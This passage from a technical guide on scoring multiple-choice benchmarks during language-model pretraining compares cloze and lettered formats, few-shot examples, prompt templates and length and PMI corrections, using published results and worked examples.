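Qian and colleagues compared the formats more systematically, using pairs of test setups that differed only in format. They checked which setup in each pair did better on monotonicity, distance from chance and ranking consistency. A format's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it won, averaged over the three measures. The win rates don't add up to 100% because the Norwegian tests also had a hybrid version.

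| | Cloze | Lettered |
|---|---|---|
| 26 models of 2 billion parameters | 76% | 20% |
| Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters | 61% | 38% |

The lettered format's average combines very different results for small and larger models. On the small models, it won only 2% of the monotonicity comparisons and 33% of the ranking consistency comparisons. On the larger models, it won 30% and 71%. So for larger models, lettered scores still rise less steadily than cloze scores but may keep the models in a more stable order, which is what a team needs when it compares recipes. The evidence is thin because there were few larger models and only the Norwegian and Finnish tests came in more than one format. A win rate also counts a narrow win the same as a wide one.

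On the small models, hybrid setups came between the other two formats, averaging 0.54 in the combined ranking of Qian and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 1, against 0.62 for cloze setups and 0.36 for lettered ones. On the larger models, hybrid was the best format for Norwegian. It might therefore suit a model for which cloze no longer works best but which still does poorly with lettered options, although one language and three models are too little evidence to rely on.

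For finished models, the best format depends on the test. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, scored 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families without any solved examples. These are the average accuracies:

| Test | Lettered | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| HellaSwag | 34.4% | 70.8% |

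The gaps are probably larger than they would be in a normal setup. For instance, the cloze prompt for MMLU was the bare question with no "Answer:" after it, and the model had no examples of the kind of continuation wanted. On ARC-Easy, the lettered format led by 26.5 points on average, whereas it led by 5.8 points for Llama 3 8B in Gu and colleagues' five-example runs (92.4% against 86.6% in cloze). The direction of the gaps is more trustworthy than their size. ARC and MMLU favour letters once a model can use them, and HellaSwag favours full text.

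Lee and colleagues also chose the format separately for each question. They first wrote rules, such as using the lettered format for "which" questions and cloze for unfinished sentences, and trained a small classifier to apply them. This lowered the MMLU score of all 22 models, by 7.9 points on average, compared with using each model's better format for every question. They then trained the classifier on the models' results, labelling each question with the format in which the model did better. HellaSwag accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, while MMLU fell by 1.2.

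Part of the HellaSwag gain may not be real, because the classifier's input included the position of the correct answer. If a model tends to pick A, the classifier can learn to choose the lettered format whenever A is correct. Even without this flaw, the method would be poorly suited to tracking training, since the best format for a question can change as the model learns. Choosing one format for each test is simpler.

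### What a late jump means

The ten 7-billion-parameter models, like GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, show that a flat lettered score doesn't mean a model lacks knowledge. Cloze scores can partly reflect guessing from the wording of the answers, but such guessing doesn't explain why the ten models' cloze scores kept rising with training.

Nor does a sudden rise in the lettered score show that knowledge arrived suddenly. A simple model of the lettered score makes this clearer. Suppose that K is the score, in percent, that a checkpoint would get if it could always use the letters, and that b is the share of questions on which it actually can. On the rest it guesses, with a 25% chance of being right. Then

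lettered score = 25 + b × (K − 25)

Here are three checkpoints with invented numbers:

| Checkpoint | K | b | Lettered score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 0 | 25 |
| Middle | 42 | 0.5 | 33.5 |
| Late | 44 | 1 | 44 |

The lettered score rises by 19 points, while K rises by only 4. Most of the increase comes from b, the ability to use the format. Real models don't divide questions this neatly, but the formula shows how a steady gain in knowledge can produce a long flat stretch and then a steep climb in the lettered score.

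The effects of instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, are further evidence that the two abilities are separate. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025), an account of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compares several small models' lettered MMLU scores before and after instruction tuning. Models with relatively little pretraining, including Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved markedly, while those that had seen more than 10 trillion tokens gained little or nothing. Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so it is much more likely to have taught the first group to answer lettered questions than to have taught them law and medicine. Gamayun had seen only 2.6 trillion tokens, so its developers had another model write four multiple-choice questions for each of a set of educational web documents, and trained Gamayun on those.

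The jump reflects more than the change of format, though. After the crossover, the lettered score climbs well past the cloze score, so the model is getting questions right that it could not get right in cloze. Some of these must be questions that make sense only with the options in view. On others, the model may be ruling out bad options, which is also a useful ability.

The timing of the jump is hard to predict. It came at about 800 billion tokens in the 13-billion-parameter run, and at about 400 billion for OLMo-7B-0424. One of the 3-billion-parameter competition models began to score above chance at around 180 billion, while the ten 7-billion-parameter models were still at chance at 210 billion. OLMo-7B and Falcon-7B were still close to chance at release.

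Comparing training recipes by their lettered scores near the crossover can be misleading. Suppose two recipes teach the same facts equally well, but one includes more quizzes or more code. Its model's lettered score could jump earlier, and at a checkpoint between the two models' jumps it would look 10 or 15 points better. The gap might vanish once the other model also learned the format. Cloze scores are less prone to this error because the model doesn't have to answer with a letter.

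### Which score to plot

A team can use cloze throughout, plot both formats, or report the better of the two.

Using cloze throughout is the best default for small models and short trial runs. *FineWeb2* scores its multiple-choice tasks this way because lettered scores are close to random early in training. In long runs and with strong models, however, cloze scores level off. The cloze curve of OLMo-7B-0424 flattened late in training while its lettered curve was still rising. Llama 3 70B gets 31% of ARC-Challenge wrong in the cloze format and 6.3% in the lettered one, so its cloze score greatly understates its ability. A flat cloze curve late in training can therefore reflect a limit of the format while the model is still learning.

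Plotting both formats avoids this mistake and takes little extra compute. A full cloze run of MMLU takes 56,168 passes through the model, and the lettered version adds 14,042, or a quarter more, though its prompts are somewhat longer. The lettered curve shows when the model has learned to use the letters, while the cloze curve shows whether it was improving before that. Until the lettered score is clearly above chance, only the cloze curve is informative. The best recipe can differ between the two formats, and a team that decides afterwards which format counts will be tempted to pick the one that favours its preferred recipe, so it should choose before the runs start.

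Reporting the better of the two is the OLMES rule, which Gu and colleagues apply separately to each model and test. This is a reasonable way to compare finished models of very different strength, since weak models get a fair chance in cloze and strong ones in the lettered format. It works badly for tracking a single model, because the curve can change format partway through. Here is an example with invented MMLU scores, in percent:

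| Training tokens | 200 billion | 400 billion | 600 billion | 800 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 36 | 38 | 39 | 40 |
| Lettered | 25 | 27 | 38 | 48 |
| Better of the two | 36 | 38 | 39 | 48 |

The combined curve rises by 2 points, then 1, then 9. The 9-point jump, between 600 and 800 billion tokens, comes from the switch in format, though a reader could mistake it for the effect of a change in the data or the learning rate. The cloze score rose by only 1 point in that stretch, and the lettered score had begun climbing 200 billion tokens earlier. The jump also inflates any estimate of noise taken from the last few checkpoints, making the score look far less stable than either format is near the end of a normal run.

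The rule can also mean comparing two models on what are in effect different tests. Under OLMES, Falcon-7B gets 42.1% on MMLU with the cloze format, and StableLM2-1.6B gets 40.4% with lettered options. These scores are 1.7 points apart, but when both models are scored in the same format, the gap is more than 2 points in either one.

Taking the higher score also inflates the result slightly when the two formats give similar scores. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher of two equally good scores will be about 0.56 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since both formats use the same questions and their errors partly overlap. But it can still bias a close comparison, because it affects models near the crossover and not those far from it.

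*IronLLM* uses cloze for early checks and the lettered format for the finished base model. This works if the report labels the two sets of scores and never joins them in one curve. A team that switches to lettered scores partway through a run should also score its saved checkpoints in that format, so that each format has its own complete curve.

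## How many solved examples, and which prompt wording

After choosing a format, a team must decide how many solved examples to put before each test question, which ones to use, and how to word the text around them. These choices can move a score by several points. Differences between teams in format and scoring method can move it much further.

### What solved examples do

A solved example is a question of the same kind as the test question, with the correct answer filled in. The cloze prompt that Gu and colleagues use for ARC-Challenge starts with a question about which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands, followed by the answer, "dry palms". Four more solved examples come next, and then the test question.

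The examples change which continuation is likely without changing the model's parameters. After a bare question, a base model might continue with a hint, a second question or a long explanation. After five short questions with short answers, it is likely to continue with another short answer. In the lettered format, the examples also show that a single letter follows "Answer:".

Qian and colleagues compared setups with five solved examples to otherwise identical setups with none. On the 26 models of 2 billion parameters, the five-example setups did better in 70% of the comparisons. Their advantage was largest on monotonicity (84%) and smaller on ranking consistency (63%) and distance from chance (61%). They also did better in all four languages and on the three larger models.

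Some of the gain in monotonicity may come from the model getting better at using the examples as it trains. A barely trained model gets little from them. In *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model trained on only 2.5 billion tokens averaged 34.5% over five tests without examples and 35.7% with five examples. Using five from the first checkpoint still makes sense, because adding them later would cause a jump in the curve.

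### Why five is usually enough

Published ARC-Challenge scores show how quickly the benefit of adding examples shrinks. The scores below are cloze accuracies in percent, with each answer's log-likelihood divided by its number of characters. The scores without examples come from Meta's Llama 2 paper, those with five from Gu and colleagues, and those with 25 from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

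| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 42.4 | 47.4 | 47.9 |
| MPT-7B | 42.6 | 46.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 | 57.1 | 59.4 |

The first five examples add 5.6 points on average, and the next twenty add 1.3. Three teams ran these tests, so some of the gaps probably come from other details of the prompt, but the pattern is the same for all four models. Twenty-five examples also make every prompt much longer, which takes more computation.

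Even a small effect can change a close ranking. When the number of examples increases from five to 25, Mistral-7B's score falls from 60.2% to 60.0% while Llama 3 8B's rises from 58.4% to 60.2%, which puts Llama 3 8B ahead.

Using five solved examples is conventional and works well, but another number may work better for a particular model. Qian and colleagues tested only zero and five. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) found that the best number ranged from zero to eight across five chat models.

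### Choosing the examples and keeping them

The examples should come from the benchmark's training questions, so that the prompt never contains a test question with its answer. Every checkpoint should also get the same examples, because otherwise the score will vary with the examples as well as with the model. Qian and colleagues chose their examples at random but fixed the random seed, so all checkpoints of all models got the same ones.

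Gu and colleagues picked their solved examples by hand. They read the training questions in batches of ten, skipped ambiguous or inappropriate ones, and looked for a variety of topics and a balance of answer letters. They didn't need to do this for MMLU because it came with five examples.

To see how much the selection matters, Gu and colleagues ran five models with three of the five examples replaced, with small changes to the wording (such as "Correct answer" for "Answer"), and with both changes. On ARC-Easy, no score moved by more than 1.5 points. On OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, Pythia-1B fell from 40.4% to 37.6% with both changes, a difference of 14 questions. Shifts of this size hardly affect a comparison between a weak model and a strong one, but they are often larger than the difference between two training recipes.

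### One test, many published scores

Scores differ much more when teams choose their settings independently. The table gives the published ARC-Challenge scores, in percent, that Gu and colleagues collected for four models besides Llama 2 7B. PMI in the table is a correction that subtracts the log-probability the answer text has without the question.

| Source | Examples | Format | Correction | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
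|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | Cloze | Per character | 47.9 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper | 0 | Cloze | Per character | 42.4 | – | 49.4 | – |
| Mistral 7B paper | 0 | Probably cloze | Unclear | – | 55.5 | 48.8 | – |
| Falcon paper | 0 | Cloze | Probably per character | 44.5 | 54.9 | 49.4 | – |
| OLMo paper | 0 | Cloze | PMI | 47.5 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3 model card | 25 | Lettered | None | – | – | 67.6 | 78.6 |
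| Gu and colleagues | 5 | Better of the two | PMI for cloze | 49.7 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 79.3 |

Mistral-7B's scores range from 54.9% to 78.6%. Its cloze score with five examples and the per-character correction is 60.2%, so the examples account for about 5 of the 24 points and the switch to letters for about 18.

Falcon-7B's scores range from 42.4% to 49.7%, although all of them use the cloze format. The two lowest seem to come from the same settings (no solved examples, scored per character), yet they are 2.1 points apart. Something not recorded in the labels must differ, such as the prompt wording.

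The usual short description of a test can leave out the most important setting. Llama 3 8B scores 60.2% on the leaderboard and 78.6% on Meta's model card, although both results are labelled "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Its lead over Llama 2 13B is less than a point on the leaderboard and 11 points on the model card. A team should therefore run any model it wants to compare against in its own setup instead of copying the score from a paper.

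### Two reasonable setups, opposite rankings

The Norwegian case from Qian and colleagues shows what differences in format and scoring can do to a decision about training data. Of the six models, four had learned from web collections (FineWeb2, HPLT 2.0, HPLT 3.0 and MADLAD-400) and two from English text that the translation systems Tower-9B and OPUS-MT had turned into Norwegian. Both setups used five solved examples and took the best score from several prompt wordings. They differed in five ways:

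| Choice | Setup A | Setup B |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Cloze | Lettered |
| Length correction | None | Per character |
| Score | Accuracy | Probability of the correct answer |
| Common scale for the tasks | 0 for chance, 1 for a perfect score | Distance from the task's average, in standard deviations |
| Averaging | Within each category of tasks, then across categories | Across all tasks |

The MADLAD-400 model came first under setup A and last under setup B, while the models trained on the two translated corpora went from the bottom to the top. The rank correlation between the two setups was −0.6, meaning that 12 of the 15 pairs of models changed order. A team choosing training data for its large model would have picked MADLAD-400 under setup A and machine-translated text under setup B.

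All five choices change at once, so we can't tell from this case which one did most to reverse the ranking. The length correction is an unlikely cause, because the answers in setup B are single letters of equal length. Combining letter answers with probability scoring is a more likely cause, because a model can raise its score under B just by expecting some letter after "Answer:", even if it can't tell which one is right.

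Each setup also includes a choice that suits models of this size poorly. Setup B uses lettered options, and setup A uses accuracy, the least informative of the scores that Qian and colleagues compared. Their best setup overall used the cloze format with the probability score and the per-character correction. The weaknesses in setups A and B make the reversal less alarming than it first looks, although many teams would have accepted either setup.

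### One prompt wording or several

A prompt template is the fixed wording into which the program inserts each question. Qian and colleagues tried three ways of using templates: taking the score from the first one only, averaging the scores from all of them, and taking the best score. Most Norwegian tasks had four to six templates, the Finnish tasks had five, and the Spanish tasks had three.

Several templates generally did better than one. The single template won only 37% of its comparisons on the small models and 35% on the larger ones. But in the combined ranking, setups with several templates averaged 0.52 and those with one averaged 0.47, a much smaller gap than the 0.26 between cloze and lettered setups. In Spanish, two of the three methods for choosing a setup favored a single template.

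Averaging the scores across prompt templates or taking the best one made little difference overall. The best score gave a larger distance from chance in 80% of 672 comparisons, and the average gave better monotonicity in 58%. The average is the safer choice because picking the best score inflates the distance from chance. At the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, the best template's accuracy was already 3.0 points above the average, though the models could hardly have known much by then.

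Each extra template requires running the whole test again. Using five templates instead of one would raise a full cloze run of MMLU from 56,168 passes through the model to 280,840. A team with little computing power can reasonably use one plain template and keep it unchanged.

Some template changes lower scores much more than rewording does. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9% on lettered MMLU with the usual layout and 48.0% when the options came before the question. Writing the labels as "(A)" instead of "A." made almost no difference (64.2%).

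The character that separates the solved examples can matter too. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and other symbols as separators. MMLU accuracy differed between the best and worst separators by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5 7B and 29.4 for Gemma 2 9B. They could make any of the three models rank first by choosing the separator. They tested instruction-tuned models in chat format, so the effect may be smaller for base models scored by log-likelihood. A newline was among the best separators, and Gu and colleagues use two newlines.

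### The space before the answer

When a prompt ends in "Answer:", the program can either add a space to the prompt and score the token "A", or score the token " A", which includes the space. Most tokenizers attach the space to the letter when ordinary text contains "Answer: A", so the second method matches what the model saw in training.

*Mind the Gap* compared the two on 15 models. On MMLU without solved examples, all 15 scored higher with the space attached to the letter, and the difference was statistically significant for 13. Llama 2 7B rose from 37.3% to 38.9%, and Gemma 3 4B from 56.3% to 58.0%. The change also moved Qwen 2.5 72B past Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. On HellaSwag, Qwen 2.5 72B gained more than 11 points.

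Attaching the space to the answer matters more than putting spaces before the letters in the option list, which Gu and colleagues do. On Llama 3.1 8B, the spaces in the option list lowered the score slightly, from 63.9% to 63.3%. It also makes sense to attach the space to the answer in the cloze format, where the program should score " pressure" and the prompt should end without a space.

### Differences between testing programs

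Testing programs make many of these choices for the user. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) compared the scoring methods of two popular programs on the same models and prompts, without solved examples. OpenCompass compares the probabilities of the four letters. The EleutherAI harness, as run in the paper, scores each letter together with the full text of its answer, with or without a correction for length. Llama 2 7B got 42.6% on MMLU by the first method and between 36.5% and 38.2% by the second. On HellaSwag, its scores ranged from 57.1% to 76.0%, mostly because of the length correction.

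*Mind the Gap* reports that LightEval, which Hugging Face used for its SmolLM3 trial runs, handles the space before the answer differently from one dataset to another. This inconsistency does no harm to the curve for a single test, as long as the program stays the same.

Updates are the greater danger during a long project. Hugging Face advises testing every change, even a library upgrade that looks harmless, because teams can otherwise spend days investigating a drop in performance that an unrelated update caused. A team can catch such problems by keeping one checkpoint with known scores and scoring it again after each update. If the results change on more than a few near-tied questions, the team should restore the old version or rescore all its saved checkpoints with the new one.

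### What to freeze and record before the first checkpoint

The table gives an example record for ARC-Easy, based largely on the settings of Gu and colleagues. A team needs one for each test.

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Questions | Test split, all 2,376 questions (or a saved list of the ones used) |
| Format | Cloze for the whole run |
| Solved examples | Five from the training split, with their exact text and order saved in a file |
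| Wording | "Question:" and "Answer:", no instruction line, two newlines between examples |
| Templates | One; if several, the average of their scores |
| Space before the answer | Part of the answer text |
| Length correction | Per character, counting the leading space |
| Score | Accuracy and the probability of the correct answer |
| Averaging | Over questions; for a combined score, the scale and weight of each test |
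| Model input | Start-of-text marker if the model needs one; limit of 2,048 tokens |
| Hardware | GPU type, batch size and numerical precision |
| Software | Exact versions of the testing program and its libraries |
| Reference scores | Results for one published model and one saved checkpoint in this setup |

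## Correcting scores for answer length and common wording

Correcting for answer length raised OLMo-1B's HellaSwag score from 50.9% to 65.2% in tests by Gu and colleagues. The correction matters only in the cloze and hybrid formats, because lettered answers are all the same length.

An answer's log-likelihood depends on how well it fits the question, but also on how long it is and how common its wording is. Dividing by length is meant to correct for length, and PMI normalisation is meant to correct for common wording.

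### Why raw scores favour short answers

Each extra token can only lower a log-likelihood, so a longer answer almost always has a lower total. Suppose the model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 50%, which is a confident prediction for ordinary text. The answer's log-likelihood is 10 × −0.69 = −6.9. A one-token answer with a probability of only 1% scores higher, at −4.6. Biderman and colleagues warn that a program using uncorrected scores may often choose the shortest option.

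These are the usual ways of scoring an answer, where log P(answer | question) is the log-likelihood:

none = log P(answer | question)

per token = log P(answer | question) / number of tokens in the answer

per character = log P(answer | question) / number of characters in the answer

per byte = log P(answer | question) / number of bytes in the answer

PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | no question)

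An unaccented English letter takes one byte of computer storage and a letter such as å takes two, so per-character and per-byte scores agree on nearly all English questions. Biderman and colleagues describe the length-corrected accuracy in their testing program as per byte, but Pimentel and colleagues report that in practice the program counts characters. A team testing in another language should check whether its program counts bytes or characters.

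Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much the question raises the log-probability of the answer. To compute it, the program scores each answer a second time with the question removed. Gu and colleagues use the bare prompt "Answer:" for this second pass, and Qian and colleagues use an empty prompt. A full cloze run of MMLU therefore needs another 56,168 passes, though they are short because the prompt contains almost nothing.

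### The same two answers under each correction

One ARC-Easy question asks what Earth's core mainly consists of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Suppose the third option read "molten magma" and a model produced these invented numbers for the two leading options:

| | iron | molten magma |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood after the question | −3.2 | −6.6 |
| Log-likelihood without the question | −8.5 | −10.0 |
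| Tokens | 1 | 3 |
| Characters | 4 | 12 |

The corrections then give these scores, and the highest score in each row is the model's answer:

| Correction | iron | molten magma | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.2 | −6.6 | iron |
| Per token | −3.2 / 1 = −3.2 | −6.6 / 3 = −2.2 | molten magma |
| Per character | −3.2 / 4 = −0.80 | −6.6 / 12 = −0.55 | molten magma |
| PMI | −3.2 + 8.5 = 5.3 | −6.6 + 10.0 = 3.4 | iron |

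The right answer is iron. Both length corrections turn a correct answer into a wrong one, while PMI keeps it correct. The question makes "iron" about 200 times more likely and "molten magma" about 30 times.

The length corrections go wrong here because dividing by length can favour long, fluent answers too much, just as the raw score favours short ones too much. Suppose the three tokens of "molten magma" have log-probabilities of −5.0 for "mol", −0.1 for "ten" and −1.5 for "magma". The first token is unlikely, but "ten" is almost certain after "mol", and "magma" is easy to guess after "molten". The two easy tokens raise the average from −5.0 to −2.2, although predicting them takes little knowledge of Earth's core. An extra token raises the average whenever its log-probability is above the current average, so at −2.2 any further token with a probability above 11% would improve the score.

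### Why token counts are risky

Suppose a second model assigns each answer the same probability as the first model does, but its vocabulary contains "molten" as one token. The log-likelihood of "molten magma" is still −6.6, but the answer now has two tokens, so its per-token score is −6.6 / 2 = −3.3. That is just below the −3.2 for "iron", so the second model gets the question right. The per-character score is still −0.55, since the text still has 12 characters.

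Pimentel and colleagues point out that two models that give every text the same likelihood can still get different per-token scores if their tokenizers differ. Gu and colleagues don't find this objection convincing, because the correction only ranks the options of one question for one model, whose tokenizer doesn't change. They are right about a single training run and about recipes that share a tokenizer. But when two models have different tokenizers, part of the gap in their accuracy can come from how each tokenizer splits the answers.

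Different tokenizers may have reversed the ranking of Falcon-7B and MPT-7B in Gu and colleagues' own HellaSwag results. MPT-7B leads by 79.6% to 79.0% with per-character scoring, and Falcon-7B leads by 78.4% to 76.5% with per-token scoring. The gaps are 6 and 19 questions out of 1,000, so chance could explain some of the reversal, and the results don't prove that the tokenizers caused it. Still, per-character scoring avoids the risk of tokenizers affecting the ranking and takes no extra work.

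### When several wordings share the probability

The wording of the options can also distort scores. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options coffee cup, whirlpool bath, cup and puddle. A capable model will give a lot of probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. Since the probabilities of all possible continuations add up to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" might score highest even though "bathtub" expresses the right idea. The researchers call this surface-form competition, a surface form being the exact wording of an idea.

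The effect can be large for answers that mean nearly the same thing. In one of their examples, GPT-3 scores explanations for why a bar closed. It gives "It was 3 AM" a log-likelihood of about −16 and a version with "3:30AM" about −20, so the second is about 50 times less probable.

PMI should help because an unusual phrase has a low probability with or without the question, so the subtraction cancels most of the penalty for unusual wording. But the researchers found that a model's probability estimates for an answer with no context varied wildly, because training doesn't prepare it to make them. They therefore kept a short piece of the prompt in the second term. For CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, they kept "? the answer is:".

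They tested this version on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, mostly without solved examples. Depending on the model, PMI gave the best score or tied for it on 62.5% to 87% of the 16 test sets. On OpenBookQA, for example, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 17.2% with no correction, 27.2% per token and 42.8% with PMI. The uncorrected score is well below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that many wrong options had shorter or more common wording than the right ones. A score clearly below chance is a good reason to check the correction before drawing conclusions about the model.

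To test whether competition explains the gains, Holtzman and colleagues used COPA, whose questions each give an event and two possible causes or effects. They reversed each question so that the model scored one fixed text, such as "the bar closed", after each of the two options. With only one text to score, different wordings can't compete, and all the scoring methods give the same answer. They conclude that competition is the main reason for the lower raw scores.

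The figures only weakly support the idea that PMI helps by correcting for this competition. Averaged over the eight models, raw accuracy was 71.9% on the original questions and 72.7% on the reversed ones, while PMI reached 74.8% on the original questions. Reversing the questions to remove the competition therefore produced only about a quarter of PMI's gain. The reversed sentences read less naturally, which may have lowered their scores, but PMI could also be helping for some other reason.

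### Does more probability on the options help?

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out how much competition could matter for a given question. The probability that the model doesn't give to the listed options is the most that other wordings could hold. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, other wordings can't have changed the answer:

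1 − total probability of the options < P(best option) − P(second-best option)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In the invented barometer example, the four options had about 0.40 between them, which leaves 0.60. The gap between "pressure" and "temperature" was only 0.08, so synonyms could have changed which one won. In the cloze format the options usually get little of the probability, so comparing the remainder with the gap can seldom rule competition out.

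Listing the options in the prompt raises their total probability. In the lettered format with one solved example, it came close to 100% for all six models tested. If competition were holding accuracy down, accuracy should have risen too. It did for FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had further training after pretraining, but it barely changed for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Two smaller base models, GPT-3 curie (about 6.7 billion parameters) and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the options had the least total probability. For both, the rank correlation between the options' total probability and accuracy across the MMLU setups was −0.84.

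The researchers also found that adding the question to the prompt raised the total probability of the MMLU options by 3 percentage points on average, but accuracy by 12 points. So a model can put more probability on the listed options without getting better at choosing among them, and a high total doesn't show that a setup is good. The results are weaker evidence about competition in the cloze format, because listing the options also changes the task. The two smaller base models may have lost accuracy because they couldn't make use of the list.

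PMI raised accuracy for every model when the prompt left out the answer options, but generally lowered it for the strongest models when the prompt included them. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend the cloze format with PMI for base models. However, they compared PMI only with uncorrected scores and left length corrections to future work, so their results don't show whether PMI is better than dividing the score by the answer's length in characters.

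They also point out that PMI introduces its own distortion by lowering the score of any answer that fits many questions. "Water", for instance, is the right answer to a lot of school science questions, so it is fairly probable even when the model hasn't seen the question, and PMI lowers its score as a result. This may partly explain why PMI's results are so uneven. When OpenAI tried a version of it for the GPT-3 paper, with a generic prompt such as "Answer:", it helped on only 5 of 17 datasets.

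### Which correction gives the best score on which test

Gu and colleagues tried all four corrections on the cloze scores of their 15 base models. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and, for each of the leading corrections, the number of models for which it was best.

| Test | None | Per token | Per character | PMI | Best for most models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | Per character (15 of 15) |
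| ARC-Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | Per character (13 of 15) |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI (10), per character (5) |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | PMI (8), per character (7) |
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI (15 of 15) |

HellaSwag needs a length correction more than any of the other benchmarks. Its options are sentences of varying length, and dividing each option's score by its character count adds 17 points on average. PMI adds less than 4. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because many of the machine-written endings stay on topic but are odd in themselves, so a model can reject them partly by how they read. PMI subtracts the log-probability that the ending has without the passage, which removes much of this evidence.

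On ARC-Easy, PMI does worse than no correction. Holtzman and colleagues found many stock phrases among the correct answers, and PMI lowers the scores of common phrases. In their tests of GPT-3 without solved examples, the raw score beat the per-token score on ARC-Easy by about 6 points at every model size. In Gu and colleagues' runs, the raw score beat the per-token score by only half a point, and the per-character score, which Holtzman and colleagues didn't try, was better than either.

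On ARC-Challenge, the better correction varied with model strength. Character normalization did best for five models: MPT-7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B (where PMI tied to one decimal place). PMI was better by 3 to 4 points for all four models under 2 billion parameters. It was also better for those four on MMLU, but only by about 1 point. These results fit with Wiegreffe and colleagues' finding that PMI helps weak models more than strong ones.

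Length and wording corrections partly correct for the same thing, which may be why they perform equally well on MMLU. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that tokenizers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so the number of tokens in an answer is a rough guide to how improbable the answer is without the question. They also suggest that models may give a little too much probability to irrelevant tokens at every step, and that the probability lost this way adds up over a long answer.

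Gu and colleagues chose PMI for ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA. They chose to normalize by character count for ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU, where PMI would double the number of forward passes for little or no gain. They judged the corrections mainly by accuracy. Qian and colleagues rightly object that a correction can raise accuracy without measuring the model better.

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, dividing each answer's score by its number of characters shrinks the penalty on "yes" slightly more than on "no", because "yes" is one letter longer. The model therefore chooses "yes" more often. With this correction, Pythia-1B rose from 56.6% to 61.1%. About 62% of the correct answers are "yes", so a model that always chose "yes" would score slightly higher still. Gu and colleagues call the gain an accidental side effect and use no correction on this test.

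### Which correction gives the most useful curve

Qian and colleagues compared no correction, per character and PMI by the behaviour of the scores during training. Across their 26 models of 2 billion parameters, each measure had a different winner:

| Measure | Correction that won most often | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Per character | 64% |
| Distance from chance | PMI | 66% |
| Ranking consistency | None | 57% |

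The per-character correction won 55% of its comparisons, averaged over the three measures. Lettered setups probably pull this figure towards 50%, because their options all have the same length. Dividing by characters therefore leaves accuracy unchanged, and each side gets half a win for the tie. The correction's advantage is probably somewhat larger in cloze setups alone.

The study's combined ranking makes the lead look much bigger, with 0.59 for characters and 0.41 for each of the others. This comparison is unfair because in Finnish, French and Spanish, the researchers had answer probability, by far their strongest kind of score, only in the per-character version. The average for characters therefore includes many setups that did well because they used answer probability. A win rate is the better guide because it compares setups that differ only in the correction.

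PMI did worst on monotonicity, winning only 18% of its comparisons. Its scores put the best model far above chance relative to the noise, but they rose less steadily from one checkpoint to the next. A plausible cause is that PMI subtracts one estimate from another, and both change as the model trains. The researchers also computed the second estimate with an empty prompt, which is close to the version that Holtzman and colleagues abandoned because it was so erratic. Adding "Answer:" to the prompt might produce smoother curves, but we can't tell from this study.

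On the three larger models, PMI's win rate for distance from chance fell from 66% to 17%. Three models is a small sample, but PMI's advantage on ARC-Challenge also tends to shrink as models get stronger. If a team uses PMI from the first checkpoint, its score curve could therefore flatten later in the run partly because the correction is helping less.

For a small model, dividing each answer's log-probability by its length in characters is the best default on all three benchmarks. It is clearly right for HellaSwag and ARC-Easy, and on MMLU a small model scores only about a point lower with it than with PMI. Only ARC-Challenge justifies the extra passes for a second curve scored with PMI, because the smallest models gain several points from it. The team should still judge that curve by whether it separates models and rises steadily, since a higher score alone doesn't make it more informative.

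### Fixing the correction before the run

The choice of correction can decide whether a new recipe looks like an improvement. Gu and colleagues' results include OLMo-7B and its updated version, OLMo-7B-0424. These are their cloze scores on CommonsenseQA, in percent:

| Correction | OLMo-7B | OLMo-7B-0424 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 71.6 | +2.6 |
| Per token | 67.9 | 59.0 | −8.9 |
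| Per character | 70.0 | 63.5 | −6.5 |
| PMI | 70.8 | 70.4 | −0.4 |

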